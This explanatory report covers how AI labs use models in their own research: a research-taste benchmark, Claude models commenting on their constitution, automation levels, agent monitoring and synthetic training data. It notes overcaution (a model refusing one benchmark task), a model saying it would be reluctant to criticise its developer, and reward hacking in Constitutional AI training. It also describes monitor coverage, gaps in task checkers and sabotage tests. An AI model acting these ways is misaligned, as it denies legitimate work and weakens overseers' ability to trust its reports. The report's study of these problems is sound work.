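Somebody has to run the experiment to find out whether a model's suggestion was good. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this for eight research tasks to measure "experimental research taste", meaning skill in designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. They keep the tasks secret so that future models cannot train on them, but they published one unused example. In it, the researcher receives about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million on which to train a small model. The pool contains over a billion tokens of German but only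 12 million of Zulu, and the two languages count equally in the score. The researcher therefore has to decide how much junk to remove and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

The model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. This stops a model from winning merely because it is a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, over at most five days. During the attempt the model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a held-out test.

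Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, used the same coding agent under the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard to beat.

Their main figure, the *compute multiplier*, is a ratio:

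compute multiplier = hours of computing the expert needs to reach a score ÷ hours the model needs to reach the same score

They compare how long the expert and the model each took to reach the worse of their two final scores. If the expert's final score took all 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model took all 40 hours to get where the expert was after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. They combine the results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1.

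Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), but refused one of the eight tasks. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This measures speed, so further improvement does not raise a model's multiplier once the model has passed the expert's final score. A separate measure of the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another on one chip. A model with a multiplier of 2 would halve the time needed on the same hardware, which is different from needing half as many chips.

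The comparison favors the experts in that it leaves out cost. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a company could buy about thirty of the model's attempts for the price of one expert attempt.

The models' habits matter as much as their scores to a developer considering their advice. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different results. The best experts measured this variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily recommend a change that had only appeared to help by chance.

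Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either. About 72 per cent of their submissions combined known techniques and 20 per cent followed standard recipes. The tasks may not call for much invention.

Developers planning a real system also lack the reliable score that these tasks provide. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't see them. People had already chosen the problem in every version, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about whether a model can identify what is worth working on.

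Developers can also ask a model to predict an experiment's result before running it. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the results of earlier experiments from the same attempts, then asked them to predict the scores. Assuming no change in score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. Models have closed about half the gap between these two figures. Accurate predictions would be especially useful for slow experiments, and Chen and colleagues suggest training models specifically to forecast whether an alignment technique will work.

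### Consulting models about their successors' principles

Some developers also ask models how their successors should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a long document describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the current approach in January and called the document a crucial part of training. The constitution's main author is Askell, who led the 2021 work on assistants as a test bed.

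According to Anthropic's acknowledgements, several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text for the human authors. Some of the wording that shapes later models may therefore have come from earlier ones. Anthropic has also committed to interviewing models when it retires them and recording any preferences they have about how it develops and uses future models.

Anthropic gives these comments no fixed weight. It promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect Claude, and says Claude's disagreement could lead it to change the document or Claude's training. But it will balance Claude's preferences against other considerations, including its commercial strategy. It explicitly does not want Claude's good behaviour on safety to depend on Claude's agreement, and it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even if Claude rejects the reasons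 for it. The models can comment but have no vote or veto, and Anthropic says it still hopes to develop more formal ways of hearing from them.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz wants a firmer commitment from Anthropic to always ask both Askell and the latest Claude Opus about changes, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. A case he describes elsewhere shows why this might help. Anthropic showed a draft of its report on Claude Mythos 5.1 to three copies of the model, and all three objected to a paragraph saying that Claude's worries about Anthropic shaping its statements about itself were not evidence that Anthropic had done so. Mowshowitz found the same claim in the later report on Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep it, but a rule like his would at least have made the disagreement public.

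The models' approval deserves little weight, because a model trained on a set of principles is likely to approve of them, whatever their merits. According to *Claude's Constitution*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the company showed four Claude models the full document and asked each 25 times whether they endorsed it. Repeating the question shows whether a model's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be a product of training.

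Training can also change how willing a model is to comment. Opus 5.5 showed less interest than earlier models in having a say in its own training, and Anthropic said it had not intended this and did not know the cause. Mowshowitz reports that the model also warned that it would be reluctant to criticise Anthropic.

A model's specific criticisms are more useful than its approval. If the model points out that two passages conflict, or that an instruction would have a bad result in some situation, developers can check the point themselves without having to trust the model's account of its own values.

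## How does AI assistance change who does the work?

A developer building its next model has to divide the work between its staff and the models it already has. Anthropic compares this to how an employee earns responsibility. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 Claude could do the first two kinds of work but was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

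The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had expected roughly this order, with engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. But some engineering tasks are much easier to automate than others. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them and 25 per cent in writing the software that runs finished models for users.

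A model does not have to succeed most of the time to be worth trying. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose a task takes a person 180 minutes, an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first costs 20 minutes of checking, plus the full 180 minutes in the 54 per cent of cases where it fails:

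20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes on average

That saves about an hour. If checking takes 90 minutes instead, the average rises to 187 minutes, and the person would be better off doing the task alone from the start. This calculation assumes that the checker notices every failure. A task that is easy to check is therefore worth delegating even if the agent often fails at it.

### A scale from AL0 to AL5

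Tracking this division of labour requires a list of tasks and an estimate of how much of each one AI does. Economists usually take their lists from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too vague for this purpose. One entry for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost all of their work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development (R&D), grouped into six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each one on the scale from AL0 to AL5.

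| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally looks things up, suggests ideas or polishes text | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
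| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

In a hypothetical example of AL3, a researcher wants to test whether a model remembers instructions given early in a long document. She decides what counts as forgetting and asks an existing model for 200 test documents. She throws out the easy ones, has the model write the scoring program, and assembles the test herself.

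An incident at Anthropic fits AL4, although the company does not assign it a level. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. It reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take a person two or three days. At AL5, Claude would have had to notice the crashes itself and deploy the fix without asking anyone.

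### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on this scale. The company had its own models rate the work described in internal records, including Slack messages. By this measure Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4 and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26 per cent that Claude led leaves at least 64 per cent at AL3, so most of the work was still done under a person's close direction.

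In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent may be doing a small part of a job or repeating another agent's failed attempt, so this is not equivalent to 30,000 extra employees.

Anthropic also published the share of computing power that went to safety, which is relevant to the worry that automated research will mostly make models more capable. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI R&D. In the R&D that AI was driving, the share was about 12 per cent. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when computing helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true shares may be higher. Some safety research also needs more human thought than computing. Still, most of the agents' computing power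 went to other goals, and one week is a small sample.

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the May figure covers only lines merged into production. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google.

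OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, agents had exceeded people on this measure only since June. The median researcher's daily AI use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from more than $600 in August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. An OpenAI researcher who directs a large team of agents is therefore probably one of the heaviest users rather than a typical one.

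All of these measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to OpenAI's total. In separate questions, the company also asked researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of the computing power and 40 per cent of the staff. These answers come closer to measuring what the agents are worth, although nobody had to make the trade.

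### More code, but how much more progress?

Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI also warned that more lines of code do not necessarily mean more research progress.

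A firm might order its programmers to double their output with AI, and then see the number of code changes they propose double. If the share of changes it later reversed did not rise, that would be some evidence that AI does not fill codebases with bad code. But the programmers could also have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller changes, and the firm would reverse only the faulty changes it noticed.

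Even sound code may do little to improve an AI company's models. If the company's staff wrote many more experiments but found good ideas only slightly faster, its measured code output would rise sharply while its models improved at nearly the old pace.

Asking staff how much faster they work avoids counting code, but their estimates can be biased. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question sensibly covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. That excludes work like a batch of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April, which nobody would otherwise have done and which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the median estimate, partly because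 many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

People can misjudge whether AI is helping them at all. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a trial by METR in which 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks in software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They were using models from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how today's tools affect speed. There is less reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) later found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on such estimates.

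Replacing the staff with a model judge introduces a different bias. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded, and it may share the agent's blind spots. The automation index has a similar weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists AI's evaluation of AI-generated work among the problems the company acknowledges. The index can also rise without people giving up any work, if Claude takes on many small tasks that nobody did before.

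Outside evaluations have sometimes been less favourable. In a November 2026 trial described in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees.

The best outside evidence on Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 key staff. It looked at how fast the company's models were improving, including unreleased ones, instead of counting code. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure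 of 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this share was very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. AI mostly assisted people and did little work fully autonomously.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR's index covers tasks that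 are easy to check, so it could overstate broader progress. Still, a doubling measured in the models themselves is better evidence than any count of code or poll of staff.

### Amdahl's law and the review bottleneck

By October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could have sped up far less because of what computer designers call Amdahl's law.

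Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share *p* of it can go *s* times faster, and the rest, 1 − *p*, cannot speed up at all. The faster part now takes *p*/*s*, so the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 80 per cent of a 40-hour job ten times faster, those 32 hours shrink to 3.2. The other 8 hours don't change, so the whole job takes 11.2 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster (40 ÷ 11.2). Even if the 32 hours shrank to nothing, the job would still take 8 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

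The same formula can reconcile the Slack polls with METR's estimate. If AI made people 12 times faster at about 55 per cent of their work, the whole would go twice as fast. This is only an illustration, since the polls compare working with and without AI while METR compares two periods.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total amount of code only so far. If engineers once spent half their time coding, and every project still needs the same mix of code and other work, their code output can at most double. An eightfold increase would be possible only if they had spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding. A more likely explanation for such an increase is that the mix has changed and engineers now produce code they would not previously have thought worth writing.

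At Anthropic, human code review is one part of the work that has not kept up. Suppose the 8 remaining hours in the 40-hour example are review. Review's share of the total time then rises from 20 per cent to 71 per cent (8 of 11.2 hours). If unfamiliar code written by a model takes 50 per cent longer to review, those 8 hours become 12, and the overall speed-up falls from 3.6 to about 2.6.

A company in this position gains more from faster review than from faster coding. Halving the 8 hours of review would bring the job down to 7.2 hours, a speed-up of about 5.6, which is more than even instant coding could achieve. The company is therefore strongly tempted to let models do the reviewing too, or to review less. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught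 about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so this is a real improvement, but the tool would still have missed the rest.

People see an even smaller part of what the agents do as they work. An automated monitor screens every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and passes about 50 to people. Those 100,000 are one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million transcripts, of which people see about one in every one to two million.

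Running experiments, like review, is hard to speed up. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if an agent wrote the code in five minutes, and OpenAI warns that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast its researchers can run experiments. Staff at Anthropic have far more new ideas and tools than the company has capacity to pursue. As experiments become quicker to write, people spend more of their time deciding which ones to run and designing tests that would show whether an idea has worked. Anthropic's experiment on research detours suggests that models can help with some of these decisions, but it does not show that they can make them alone.

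AI assistance also changes how colleagues deal with each other. Researchers at OpenAI now post less in an internal channel for help with technical faults, and one team has closed its staffed support sessions. An Anthropic employee described small favours between colleagues as a "gift economy" that Claude is replacing. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but people have fewer reasons to talk and may, over time, lose some of the skill they need to check its work.

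### What would settle the question?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that would supplement figures on code output. Several concern the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company's code output could double whether this gap shrank or grew, so code figures alone wouldn't show which had happened.

One proposal is to use time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their days between coding, review and other work. The records would provide a value for *p* in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that is sped up, which outsiders can now only guess. They would also show whether people use the time they save on coding for checking. The difficulty is privacy, since few people want software to track how they spend each hour.

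Controlled experiments could replace guesses about productivity. Researchers would give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and teams of both, then compare the results. These trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and the choice of tasks can determine which group does best. Well-defined tasks that split easily into parts favour AI working alone, while long, ambiguous tasks favour teams.

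A company could check whether review is keeping up by going back over AI-generated code and analyses and recording how many were faulty, grouped by how closely people had reviewed them. If 2 per cent of closely reviewed changes had faults, against 6 per cent of lightly reviewed ones, the company would have a rough idea of how many more faults lighter review lets through, provided the two groups contained similar work. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the most laborious measurements, because someone has to tag each piece of work and track what happened to it. A company could also instruct a model to sabotage an experiment in a closed test environment and count how often its checks catch the attempt. This would measure how well the checks work, but not how likely a model is to attempt sabotage unprompted.

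Some of the other measurements take little effort. A company could list which actions its AI systems may take without human approval, and survey staff on how far AI influences major decisions such as whether to start a large training run. It could also report computing as a share of its total research spending. A rising share may mean that machines are replacing labour, but it may equally mean that the company is training a bigger model, so this figure should be read alongside others. Where a measurement is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

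Epoch AI's task list would make such reports easier to compare. OpenAI has already used the list's six categories to sort the work it gives to agents and found growth in all of them since January, although writing code remained by far the largest use. If several companies rated the same sixty tasks and let outsiders check a sample, readers could see whether "AI leads 26 per cent" at one company means the same at another. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are subjective and warns that a list based on how people do research could miss what matters if AI systems come to work differently. For example, an AI system that can share its results directly with other systems may never need to write a memo summarising them.

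## How do earlier models produce training data for later ones?

A person can read only a tiny part of the training data that models now write for other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic.

Depending on the method, the earlier model writes questions, writes answers, grades another model's answers, or writes a program that does the grading. Most developers combine several methods.

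### Growing a dataset from a few examples

Writing thousands of sample requests and replies is hard for people because it takes imagination to think of varied tasks and expertise to solve them. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used a pretrained model for both. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), which built on the method, Self-Instruct starts with 175 human-written tasks.

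Developers show a model some example tasks and ask for more. The model writes an output for each new task, and an input if the task needs one. For "correct the grammar of this sentence", it writes both a faulty sentence and its correction. Developers remove poor or repetitive tasks, add the rest to the examples and generate another batch. Finally, they fine-tune that same model on the whole collection. Alpaca, a model from 2023, combined this method with distillation by taking its answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

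In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with answers instead of requests. They treated web pages written by people as answers and had a model write a request that each page might answer. The model then selected the best pairs for fine-tuning. After two rounds, the resulting model beat every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that did not use distillation. One attraction of this approach is that the model learns to produce answers written by people.

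At a much larger scale, the main difficulty is repetition. To reduce it, the K2-Horizon team used "diversity knobs", features of a prompt that can vary independently. For example, fifty topics, ten levels of difficulty and eight kinds of reader would give 4,000 different prompts. The team had about 66 billion combinations for programming tasks alone. It also based some of the writing on documents from an index of 994 million web pages.

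The team tested the results for variety by compressing them, since repetitive text shrinks more. The final data compressed about as much as natural web text and code. This is a sensible test for repeated wording, but it could miss ideas repeated in different words.

### Sorting and repairing web text

Developers have a large model grade a sample of web pages, train a small classifier to predict those grades, and run the classifier on all the pages. Having the large model grade billions of pages would cost too much.

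Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced a case in which one model helped select another's training data. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated text for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected mathematical web pages for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Llama therefore influenced what SmolLM3 learned without writing any of those pages. SmolLM3's documentation did not name Llama as a source.

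The K2-Horizon team graded 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers and kept the highest of the three grades for each. This can retain a good page that two classifiers graded too low, but it can also retain a bad page that only one graded too high.

Models can rewrite both web pages and code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba to rewrite programs as training data for its open model Olmo 3.

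Some model-written text gets into training data by accident. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes how an early version of the model repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up, because Anthropic had unknowingly collected Claude 3's output from the web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek filters mass-produced, machine-generated pages out of its web data to lower the risk of *model collapse*, the loss of rare content and variety as successive generations of models train on model-written text.

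### One prompt through Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and wrote 16 principles for its behaviour.

In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant agrees and recommends an app. The researchers then tell it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. In its critique, it says that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against hacking. They repeat the critique and revision four times for each request, picking a principle at random each time.

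For fine-tuning, the researchers pair each revised reply with the original request and leave out the harmful reply and the critiques. They train a fresh pretrained model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful replies. The penalty is the usual −ln *p* for each token of the revised reply, so the new model learns to give the better answer immediately.

The fine-tuned model then writes two new answers, A and B, to the wifi request. A feedback model reads the request, both answers and a principle, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each answer. Suppose it gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, with the rest on irrelevant tokens. The researchers scale these to add up to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. They store the request, the two answers and the scaled probabilities.

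Many such records train a *preference model*, which gives any answer a score. If A and B score *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, the usual formula for the probability that A is better is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

and the penalty for this record is

−0.75 ln *P* − 0.25 ln(1 − *P*)

The penalty is lowest when *P* is 0.75, which happens when A scores about 1.1 more than B. If the record only named A as the winner, a wider gap would always reduce the penalty, and the preference model would become overconfident. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 100 per cent, so they limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent.

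In the last stage, the assistant answers more requests, and the preference model's score for each answer is the assistant's reward. This is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*. This stage doesn't use the critique, and the feedback model's judgements affect the assistant only through the score.

People still wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful replies, and a model wrote the rest. People also supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. In tests, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness.

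The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were usually still better than the original replies. Too much training also led to reward hacking, where the assistant responded too harshly to harmful requests or added a stock phrase telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Marking against a rubric

A preference label records which answer is better but not why. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a model judge can check one at a time. For a question about why a program crashed, the rubric might give 0.5 for naming the faulty file, 0.3 for explaining the fault and 0.2 for suggesting a repair. An answer that names the file and suggests a repair but doesn't explain the fault would earn 0.7.

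*GRADS* (2026) tested this kind of marking on a small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-4B. Fine-tuning on generated questions, along with the search and reasoning steps behind each answer, clearly improved the model in all three subjects. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning for 30 steps on 240 questions, with a judge that checked answers against weighted claims. Scores rose by too little to rule out chance, though the model used up to 19.5 per cent fewer tool calls. The run was short and a longer one might have raised scores more, but the same judge also marked the final test, which should have favoured the trained model.

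DeepSeek uses rubrics more ambitiously. On tasks that no program can check, the model in training also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. This saves a great deal of labour, but when judging, the model may overlook the same errors it makes when answering.

Other developers use or adapt another company's model as a judge. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to judge answers that a program couldn't check. For Nemotron 3 Super, the chip company Nvidia built its reward model on a larger Qwen model and trained it partly on people's preferences.

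### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

A student model, the model being trained, learns little from a bare answer such as "*x* = 7". A *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its answer, shows how to reach that answer. Developers collect problems, have a stronger model write out solutions, remove or repair the bad ones, and fine-tune the student on the working as well as the answers.

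*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a recent model fine-tuned on about 5.27 million examples. Of these, 51 per cent teach mathematics and code using the output of two teacher models, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasoning is switched on in 85 per cent of the mathematics and code examples. Another 28.7 per cent of the total teach tool use. When an answer is wrong, the team has a teacher model correct it instead of discarding the problem.

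A student trained this way practises continuing the teacher's work, but later it will have to continue from its own steps, including its mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the solution while the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point. The student then learns from those probabilities in the situations its own steps lead to.

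DeepSeek measures the gap between the two models with a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*t*)

Here *q* is the student's probability for a token, *t* is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible next token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gives each 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, *D* is about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, *D* falls to about 0.04.

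DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of them to teach the final DeepSeek-V4 model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. This approach lets developers train each skill separately and still release a single model.

A student model can score higher than its teacher. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a model to write questions that would be useful to a particular student. On one coding test, the student scored about 35 per cent and its teacher 33.7 per cent, though this is a small lead from one pair of models. The questions do not have to be hard. In one mathematics comparison, a simple-looking generated question gave about 1.5 times as much signal per token as a real one, even though the student got both wrong.

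### Tasks that mark themselves

To make a task for reinforcement learning, an earlier model has to write the problem, any supporting files and a checker. For example, it might write a small accounting program, introduce a bug and add tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Developers can check the tests by running them on the program with and without the bug. Gaps in the checker make reward hacking more likely, since the later model will get thousands of chances to find them.

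The difficulty of the task also matters. DeepSeek's specialists learned through *group relative policy optimization*, which compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, each attempt gets

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts pass and a pass earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore want tasks that the successor solves only some of the time.

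A modest number of tasks can produce a large amount of training data. The pools for the Turing model contained about 76,000 prompts: 35,500 in mathematics, 16,000 in code, 16,200 in following instructions and 8,500 for agents. Its training settings imply about 3.1 million attempts at them.

Successful attempts can also become fine-tuning data. *Tmax* (2026) generated 2,200 environments in which an agent works by typing commands, and had Qwen 3.6 27B attempt each one eight times. Removing attempts with unreadable tool calls left 16,500, of which about 8,000 had succeeded.

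A record of an earlier model's attempt at a task also contains user messages and tool output, which the later model should not learn to imitate. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) keeps this text as context but leaves it out of the loss, so the later model learns what to do after an error message without learning to write one.

The amount of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also matters. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), starting with a moderately fine-tuned model gave the best results. This may be because heavy fine-tuning makes a model's attempts so similar that there is little to compare.

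### Why mathematics and code gain most

Suppose a model generates 100,000 answers, and 20 per cent of them are wrong. A filter removes 90 per cent of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 2,000 wrong answers and 72,000 right ones, so only 2.7 per cent of the remaining 74,000 are wrong.

On harder questions, the model might get 80 per cent wrong. The same filter would then leave 8,000 wrong answers and 18,000 right ones, so 31 per cent of the remaining data would be wrong. Running the filter again would help only if it caught errors it had missed the first time. A filter that works well on easy material can therefore fail on the difficult material needed to train a more capable successor.

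Mathematics and code allow much better filters. Developers can compare a result with a known answer, run a program against tests, or put a formal proof through a proof checker. They can also use a checker to get data that is better than the model's usual work. If a model solves a problem once in 20 tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup> ≈ 96 per cent

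If an earlier model attempts a math problem 64 times, a checker can find an attempt with the correct final answer, and the later model can train on it. Developers would have no equally reliable way to pick the best of 64 versions of a legal opinion. Even in mathematics, comparing final answers does not catch faulty working that happens to lead to the right number.

The K2-Horizon team chose not to check most of its synthetic pretraining data, which includes reasoning traces for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. It argues that a model learns from each token separately. A solution containing "2 + 2 = 5" has one bad token among perhaps thousands of good ones, and discarding the whole solution would waste the good tokens and reduce variety. The team removes only faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as cut-off text and endless loops.

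This argument is reasonable for scattered errors in pretraining, where the model learns from each token separately. It is weaker if the earlier model repeats the same mistake, because the later model may learn it as a pattern. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a single reward usually covers the whole attempt.

### Text about how the assistant should behave

An earlier model can also write about its successor. Suppose a developer wants model N+1 to ask before deleting a user's files. Model N could write articles, stories and discussions in which an AI assistant does this and explains why. Model N+1 would then train on these documents as it does on any other text.

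A sample conversation shows the right behaviour in one situation, whereas a document can state the general rule and the reasons for it. Developers hope the model will then apply the rule in situations that no example covers. But it might learn only to describe the rule, so they still have to test whether it follows the rule.

According to Anthropic, Claude uses its constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including material that helps a model understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. This extends the 2022 method from short principles to a long document, and from revising answers to explaining the values behind them.

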